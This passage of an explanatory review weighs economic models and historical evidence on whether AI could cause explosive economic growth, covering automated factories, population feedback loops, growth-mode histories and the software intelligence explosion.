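A larger AI workforce would also produce more ideas. Doubling the number of machines and AI workers would double output even with unchanged technology, and better technology would raise it further. Under Bloom and colleagues' estimates, growth would accelerate even if doubling all physical inputs raised output by only 60 percent.

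Their second argument needs no new ideas, because the number of AI workers could itself grow very fast. In their model, with labour's exponent at 0.7, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that the cost in 2023 was also about $15,000, assuming that an AI needs as much computing power as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, an AI worker would have cost $150,000, and growth of 30 percent would have been impossible. They expect hardware prices to halve every 2.5 years, so the cost would take about eight years to fall to $15,000.

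The estimate leaves out robot bodies, which matter for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of about $100,000 for the kind of industrial robot that welds cars. The world would also need many more chips. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers as capable and efficient as a human brain. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it could run that many AI researchers in about six years.

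The third argument is that automation could cause a burst of growth even if it did not raise the growth rate permanently. If machines took over 90 percent of tasks and people concentrated on the rest, output could rise 100-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Even if that rise took 17 years, output would grow by about 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument the weakest of the three, because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks and because the change could take much longer.

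They then assess nine objections, judging how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are huge, and countries compete | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital run short | Output could first grow about 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Automation happens slowly | The last tasks to be automated add the most output | Unlikely |
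| AI does not reliably do what people want | This would have to keep a large share of tasks in human hands | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | The number of AI workers could still grow fast | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | Output could still rise severalfold | Very unlikely |
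| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them made it possible to manufacture labour | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit production | Today's economy is far below those limits | Very unlikely |

Yet Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all work. Objections that are each unlikely to be right can together make the outcome this uncertain. If each "unlikely" objection had a 10 percent chance of being right, each "very unlikely" one had a 3 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 48 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are not independent. For example, very capable AI would help with several of these problems at once, so the combined risk is smaller than the separate risks suggest.

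Their reply on regulation relies partly on history. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers took out machines and blueprints. This is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about whether countries would restrict a technology at home, since Britain was eager to use its own machines.

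### How quickly factories could copy themselves

The objections about land, energy and capital are the easiest to test with data. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, describes three stages of physical growth after AI has automated mental work. First, AI directs human workers, watching through cameras and telling each person what to do next. Later, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines assemble products at close to the fastest speed that physics allows.

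Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, mainly by bringing average workers and firms up to the level of the best. This figure is very uncertain because they multiply three rough estimates. Some of the most productive firms, for instance, may owe their advantage to better equipment, which advice from AI could not supply.

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think fully automated factories could double the stock in about a year, and that growth would then speed up as people and AI learned to make robots more cheaply. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the stock would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, and the next doubling would take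 about six weeks. They think doublings might eventually take only days or weeks, because fruit flies can reproduce that fast. Fruit flies show that small organisms with brains can copy themselves quickly, but not that a system able to build car factories and chip plants could do the same.

The estimate of about a year for the first doubling has stronger support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving calculates how fast a fully automated economy could expand. Binder combines the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on each industry's equipment. This is the AK calculation with about 400 industries instead of one, and with all output reinvested.

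His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obstacles one at a time, while keeping today's production methods. Each row in the table includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time at current operating hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
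| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes a month to start producing, buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and could pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy takes much longer to double because robots are only a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing and data centres together make up about 2 percent of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. Making robots and computing power ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

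Consumption slows growth more than any of the physical obstacles in the table. The last row corresponds to annual growth of about 26 percent at current hours and 38 percent with factories running day and night, so only the second rate passes the 30 percent threshold. These rates measure physical output, and Binder does not convert them to GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would fall so far that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value.

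The table also describes an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow that fast. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's industries without letting consumption fall. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, so it grows more slowly. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to start producing, energy production doubles in 4.3 years, growing about 17 percent a year, and doubles again in another 2.3 years, growing about 35 percent a year.

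These delays are achievable only if people and robots can build faster than is usual today. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With a delay of a full year and a saving rate of 30 percent, the first doubling of energy production takes almost seven years. Investment on this scale also has little precedent. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, but it could copy technology those countries already had.

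Chip plants may be harder to expand quickly than ordinary factories. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the necessary capital to matter much, though he had not studied them in detail and accepted that his industry categories might hide a bottleneck. A small share of spending is not strong evidence that chips won't delay growth, because even a minor input can do so if nobody can make more of it quickly, for example because only one company supplies an essential machine.

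The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter already grows about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that growth comes from better chip designs, and some from using existing plants to make AI chips instead of other products, so it does not show that chip plants can multiply that fast.

This bottleneck is more serious the more computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers, but the plausible estimates he cites span a factor of 10,000. If the requirement were a hundred times his central estimate, the same server would replace only about one worker, and the economy would need far more chips. He accepts that a requirement a thousand times his estimate could slow growth a great deal, but he expects better software to lower the requirement fairly soon.

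Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that rival companies or countries might keep expanding to stay ahead of one another. Binder makes a similar point with two equally large economies that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, doubling their output about every ten months. If one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years. This gives countries a reason to save more, but it also means the fastest growth depends on governments or owners who want industrial capacity for its own sake. Ordinary consumers might prefer to save less and work less.

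### What land, energy and minerals would do

Machines that can build more machines still cannot make more land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They also estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold, by comparing current use with the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Trammell and Korinek's figure is more than 5,000-fold.

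These limits would eventually stop growth, but output could rise a lot first. It would grow 1,000-fold in 26 years at 30 percent a year, or in only ten years if it doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar argue that people have always found a way around shortages of essential resources. In the past, however, output took decades to double, which left much more time to find new deposits or replace a scarce material with a common one.

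Scarcity would also slow growth long before anything ran out. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this effect, 5 percent of income always goes to land and other natural resources, and nearly all the rest goes to machines. Output growth then settles at g/(1−α), the formula from the Solow model, with α at 0.95 instead of one third. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would therefore support output growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Unlike in the AK model, growth would depend on continued technological progress.

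That model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between natural resources and everything else. If the elasticity were 0.5 and resources received 5 percent of income today, no amount of machinery could raise output more than 20-fold unless people learned to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of this elasticity are often well below 1 over short periods but rise over longer ones. A very fast expansion would give people less time to adapt, so it might run into these limits sooner than a slow one.

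Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Other minerals would matter much less. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital as they do now, but mining is such a small part of the economy that all the mineral mines together would reduce growth by only about two percentage points a year. A commenter suggested that gold and silver might be an exception, since extracting today's amounts from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics manufacturers would need to find substitutes or use much less.

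Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth more than the table of doubling times suggests. With factories running day and night, Binder's model gives a doubling time of 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar power and batteries, compared with 1.0 years in the corresponding row of the table. If construction delays and consumption slowed growth in the same proportion as they do in the table, output would double every 3.0 to 3.4 years, growing 23 to 26 percent a year. That is below the threshold for explosive growth, though about ten times today's rate. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough for a reliable supply.

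Better technology could shorten these times. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that factories without people would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. But energy also limits how fast the economy can double. The fourth part expresses this limit as the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel took a year to do this, and all its output went into making more panels, an economy running on such panels would take at least about eight months to double, however cheap its robots were.

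## Did growth speed up in the past when more output meant more people?

For most of history, labour was a reproducible factor, meaning that people could increase it by spending output on it. A better harvest fed more children, more of them lived to work and have children of their own, and some of them had ideas that improved later harvests. Several economists think this loop made growth speed up for thousands of years, until richer families began to have fewer children. If they are right, AI workers could restart the loop, because robots that build robots would make labour reproducible again.

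### How the loop makes growth accelerate

The best-known version comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and rests on two assumptions. The first, taken from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to the level at which births only just replace deaths. The second is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention, technology improves faster in a larger population.

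With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A p^α

where p is population and A is technology. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/p, or A/p^(1−α). If income always returns to the same level, p^(1−α) has to rise in proportion to A, so

growth rate of population = (growth rate of A) / (1−α)

The assumption about inventors makes the growth rate of A equal to gp, where g is each person's research productivity. Therefore

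growth rate of population = gp / (1−α)

A population twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is called hyperbolic growth. Total output grows the same way because income per person stays constant.

The result weakens if ideas get harder to find. With Charles Jones's ideas production function, the growth rate is proportional to p^(λ − (1−α)β) instead of p, where 1−α is the share of income that goes to land. If λ is 1, growth accelerates only when β is below 1/(1−α). Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of the land share, which puts the limit at 3. The estimate of β for the modern American economy is 3.1, so growth would not have accelerated with those numbers. In a version with tools and livestock as well as land, Kremer uses a land share of one tenth, which raises the limit to 10. Nobody has measured β for ancient farmers, so we can't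 tell from theory alone whether their growth sped up.

### Two tests of the theory

Kremer compared the growth of world population with its size, using estimates that go back a million years. In the simplest regression, annual growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for every extra billion people. The table shows the growth rates that this regression predicts for several years, including 2019, which is long after his data end.

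| Year | World population | Growth predicted by the line | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | 4.0% | about 1% |

Kremer's other test uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and about 0.03 in Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people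 of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that five regions would rank in order of size by chance only once in 120 times.

This is better evidence for the loop than the regression is, because it doesn't depend on exact population figures. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, the result for the Americas was 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated density.

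### How the loop ended

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and calculated, presumably in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

Population had stopped following the curve decades earlier. Birth rates fall as countries grow rich, a change called the demographic transition. It began around 1880 in rich countries, and worldwide the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Economists point to several causes. For example, when wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, and they choose to educate a few children well instead of having many.

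In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback loop between population and technology eventually ends. Population can only grow so fast, so as technology accelerates, output starts to grow faster than population and income per person rises. Once income is high enough, birth rates fall. The slowdown in population growth after 1960 is therefore compatible with the loop having worked before then. But it doesn't count as a successful prediction, because the slowdown was already visible when Kremer added it to the model.

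### Twelve thousand years of output

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fitted a curve to world output instead of population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an equation that is roughly

growth rate = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s reflects how much of its output the world reinvests and δ is usually negative, for knowledge and equipment that people lose. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, growth tends to accelerate. The shocks matter because their effects build up: a plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything that follows from it. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated each departure from it as a separate error.

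Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC, so the growth rate rises 46 percent each time output doubles. Starting from its 2019 level, output in the equation reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability is valid only if one equation governs all of history, which is in doubt. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

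The equation fits modern history poorly in two periods. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than the equation predicted, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in ten. He agrees, in a reply to a critic, that growth may have accelerated in bursts. More recently, growth has been slower than the equation predicts. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which should have raised the growth rate by almost half, but growth was no faster at the end of that period than at the start. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for much longer.

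### How much the ancient data can show

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, criticizes this data. It traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The output figures are no more reliable. Roodman assumed that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year, used historians' estimates for AD 1, and filled in the years between by assuming that income rose with population.

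The evidence that growth sped up before 1500 depends on one uncertain estimate of world population around AD 1. Kremer's main source puts it at 170 million, which means population grew by 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and sped up to 0.06 percent from then until 1500. Kremer also prints Colin Clark's estimate of 256 million for AD 14, which would mean growth slowed from 0.04 to 0.03 percent. Roodman tested his result against errors in the data, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But he raised or lowered all the ancient figures together, so his test doesn't show how an error in just one of them would affect the result.

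Garfinkel ran a regression on population up to 1700 and could not rule out exponential growth. His estimate of the exponent that Roodman calls B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Farming societies depended on muscle, wind and wood, had few schools and did almost no organised research, and all of this changed within a few centuries. He also doubts that inventions drove most growth before then. Farmers cleared new land and spread existing crops, and part of the population surge after 1500 probably came from potatoes and maize brought from the Americas.

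The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in the discussion that followed but drew a different conclusion. He argued that discarding the unreliable figures removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without adding any for sudden jumps. In the better-documented period since 1500, growth rose over several centuries, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a switch from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition spreading from country to country would also look gradual. The evidence they discuss doesn't clearly favor either account.

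Growth has clearly sped up over the long run, however bad the data are. If the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC had multiplied by even 0.3 percent a year, there would have been about 40 quintillion people 10,000 years later. Growth must have been far slower than 0.3 percent a year for most of history, while world output now grows by about 3 percent a year.

### History as a few separate jumps

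*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output over two million years as three modes of growth, each with its own constant rate, with a jump in the rate between one mode and the next.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

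In this account, a faster-growing way of life starts small inside the old economy and eventually outgrows it. Farming took over abruptly because it competed with foraging for land and workers, while industry took over gradually because it complemented farming. Better farming freed people to work in factories, and factories supplied farms with better tools.

Each growth mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson reasons that another jump of that size would bring a doubling time of about one to two weeks, probably within a century. This forecast rests on very little data. He uses only three ratios, and one of them compares foraging with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, not with another economy. He also fitted a version with four modes, in which industry doubles output every 15 years. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time between about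 three weeks and four years.

The three-mode version has also predicted growth poorly since. It implies that world growth should have reached about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, on its way to 11 or 12 percent, but actual growth was between 3 and 4 percent. Hanson's own check, using only data up to 1900, favored the four-mode version, which predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth, and actual growth was 37-fold.

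More recently, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that between jumps, productivity rises by a constant absolute amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. If it continues, the percentage growth rate will gradually fall until something causes another jump.

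A history of jumps removes the reason to expect growth to accelerate on a schedule. It doesn't in itself make fast future growth unlikely, nor does it show whether AI would cause another jump.

### Whether AI workers could restart the loop

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the loop to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more people and then more ideas. Afterwards, more ideas raised incomes but no longer led to more people. The number of researchers still rose, but only fast enough to keep growth steady. AI that could do research and most other work would restore the loop. Its ideas would improve chips and software and create wealth to buy more computers, which would run more AI workers.

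Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon after birth rates began to fall, which fits the idea that a loop between output and population had been speeding it up. But a one-off industrial transition would also have left growth fast and steady afterwards. Davidson acknowledges that most research on long-run growth emphasises this kind of structural change, which gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth. He still thinks the loop played an important part, citing Kremer's evidence from isolated regions.

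The two loops also differ in ways that can't be tested against the historical record. A child takes about fifteen years to become a worker, while a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the chips, so the AI loop could run much faster. But extra output becomes extra AI workers only if someone chooses to invest it, whereas extra food became extra people without any planning, as long as incomes stayed near subsistence. The old loop also produced workers who could do every job. AI would have to do nearly all the work of finding and applying ideas, or the remaining human tasks would limit the pace.

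The case for an AI loop therefore depends mainly on whether AI can replace workers, how much of output people reinvest and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The historical record is a reason not to treat 150 years of steady growth as a law. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10 percent, and gave at least 25 percent to a slowdown in which the world economy doubles only about every 50 years by 2100. The first figure combines a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives early enough with a chance of over a third that explosive growth then follows. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but is now certain that such AI will arrive in time would put the probability of explosive growth at a little over one in three.

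## Can AI research speed itself up as ideas get harder to find?

AI research is one of the first kinds of work that AI might take over completely, because almost all of it happens on computers. Better AI software could then do more research and produce still better software, even without new chips. Although it would not necessarily accelerate, this software feedback loop could be very fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can put improved software to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to build.

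### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for acceleration in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord notes that the argument relies on each machine building a successor that is even better at building machines.

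Even if every machine designs a better one, Good's conclusion follows only if each improvement helps enough with finding the next. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 percent better than itself, the second designs one that is 25 percent better than itself, the third manages 12.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than 2.4 times as good as the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good, arguing that even if AI can do all AI research, an explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if research also needs something that AI can't supply.

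### When the loop accelerates

The ideas production function can supply that condition. In the equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Once AI does all the research, L depends on how much compute the AI researchers have to run on, C, and on how efficiently they use it. If L = CA, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

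Suppose that λ is 1 and that efficiency starts out tripling every year, which is close to its recent pace. If β is 0.5, efficiency reaches infinity in about 1.8 years. If β is 1.5, growth slows, and by the time efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing by only 12 percent a year.

| Rise in efficiency | Time if β = 0.5 | Time if β = 1 | Time if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.25 years | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
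| 100-fold | 1.64 years | 4.2 years | 16 years |
| 1,000-fold | 1.76 years | 6.3 years | 56 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.82 years | 13 years | 1,800 years |

Early on, the three cases are hard to tell apart. After six months, efficiency has risen 1.9-fold if β is 0.5 and 1.6-fold if β is 1.5. Today's measurements of algorithmic progress might not detect that difference.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a similar case for chips in 1985, as Ord recounts. If AI did the research that makes chips faster, each doubling of chip speed would halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Solomonoff's example leaves out β, but sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers.

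All these calculations assume that research doesn't speed up at first when AI takes over from people, but it probably would. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. If the switch made research ten times as fast at the start, progress would slow from then on with β at 1.5, but efficiency would still rise 100-fold in about 20 months before its growth rate fell back to its old level. At a steady threefold a year, the same rise would take more than four years.

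Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats the initial speed-up and the later acceleration as separate questions. Even a feedback loop that eventually slows down could produce several years' worth of progress in one or two years.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The equation L = CA describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability never changes. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and argues that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. The difference matters because having more researchers cannot always make up for their limited ability. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, the 2019 language model, would probably have little effect on the world.

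A developer with a better training algorithm can train the same AI with less compute, or a more capable one with the same compute. Ord regards the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more capable and would presumably do some of both.

Cunningham and colleagues cite figures implying that if training efficiency doubles, and developers use the gain to train more capable AI, the improvement is worth roughly as much as having two to four times as many AI workers. On that estimate, L would rise at least as fast as A, and perhaps twice as fast. But the estimate comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it out of date.

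Ho and Whitfill see reasons to adjust the estimate of the loop's strength in either direction. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would strengthen the loop. But decades of research have plausibly raised intelligence more slowly than efficiency, which would make the loop weaker when measured in intelligence.

Rapid gains in efficiency might also not make AI more capable at most kinds of work. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, at work whose results a computer cannot check. An AI could then keep getting better at improving algorithms without becoming a good manager or biologist.

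Some improvements are also limited in size. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50 percent of a chip's potential and so can become at most twice as fast. Gains are also limited when AI can improve only part of a process. If training involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. Progress of this kind could accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

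### What past software research implies

Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research, is above 1. The ratio is easier to measure than λ and β separately because, when progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For American productivity as a whole, it is about 0.3, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures.

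Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated it for five kinds of software.

| Software | Period | β | Return to research (λ/β) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic problem solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.65 | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
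| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. All the estimates of β are far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, so the difficulty of improving software has grown much more slowly than that of improving the economy as a whole.

Only the chess estimate uses detailed data. Erdil and colleagues worked out how much less computing Stockfish needed over time to play equally well, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from fitting the whole equation. This shortcut works only when progress is steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it began to use a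 neural network.

For each of the other four, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of progress over the whole period. They combined it with a count of the people who published papers on the subject and broad initial assumptions about λ and β. The results depend heavily on whom they counted. Their figures imply that the number of researchers applying deep learning to computer vision nearly doubled every year, as can happen in a new field. If relevant effort, including work in neighbouring fields, grew half as fast, the return would be about twice as high.

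It is also hard to show that more effort caused the progress. In the chess data the link is statistically significant, though Erdil and colleagues warn that a different model could overturn that result. Developers may also have worked hardest when improvements looked easiest to find, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The American data give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity.

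Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. But counting a field's papers misses ideas that come from outside the field. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to work on computer vision.

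Ho and Whitfill then tried a second measure, using OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute between 2022 and 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Weighting compute at two thirds of research effort gives a return of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so the true return could be higher. The feedback loop would be much weaker than these estimates imply if AI researchers had to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. In the simplest version of that case, they would divide all their estimates by three, which would put all of them below 1.

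Researchers at Forethought have adjusted the same kind of evidence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate a return between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for limited compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulate the loop with fixed compute and a limit to how good software can become. They estimate a return of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting it up by a large amount for gains in capability and down for scarce compute. Both adjustments rely heavily on judgement. Forethought concludes that the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress if no law or policy holds it back.

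Small differences in the return would greatly change the outcome. Chan and colleagues calculate that with Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9, and no other obstacle, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. In the simple equation, with λ at 1 and efficiency initially tripling each year, a tenfold speed-up takes 1.7 years if the return is 1.9 and 4.9 years if it is 1.2, but never happens if it is 0.96.

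All of this work applies the equation far outside the conditions economists designed it for. The number of human researchers in an economy grows by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation allows almost instant progress if the workforce is large enough, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. They recommend experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing their discoveries.

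### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is when people still do much of the research. They divide the loop into three steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research leads to better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1.

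They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the first step, they use the finding that models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher, and assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the score by the same amount. For the third step, they set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and compute have all roughly tripled each year.

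Nobody has measured the second step well, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, research productivity has to rise as fast as efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI, so those seven points have to roughly triple research productivity. Their threshold is a gain in research productivity of about 15 percent per point.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

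That figure is more likely too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Also, when AI makes engineers more productive, research productivity rises by less, because research needs compute as well as labour.

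The threshold is just as uncertain. If the return to research were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would be a gain of 8 percent per point, which the estimate of 9 percent would exceed. If the return were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of AI development is included, which would put the return near 2. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make the return lower.

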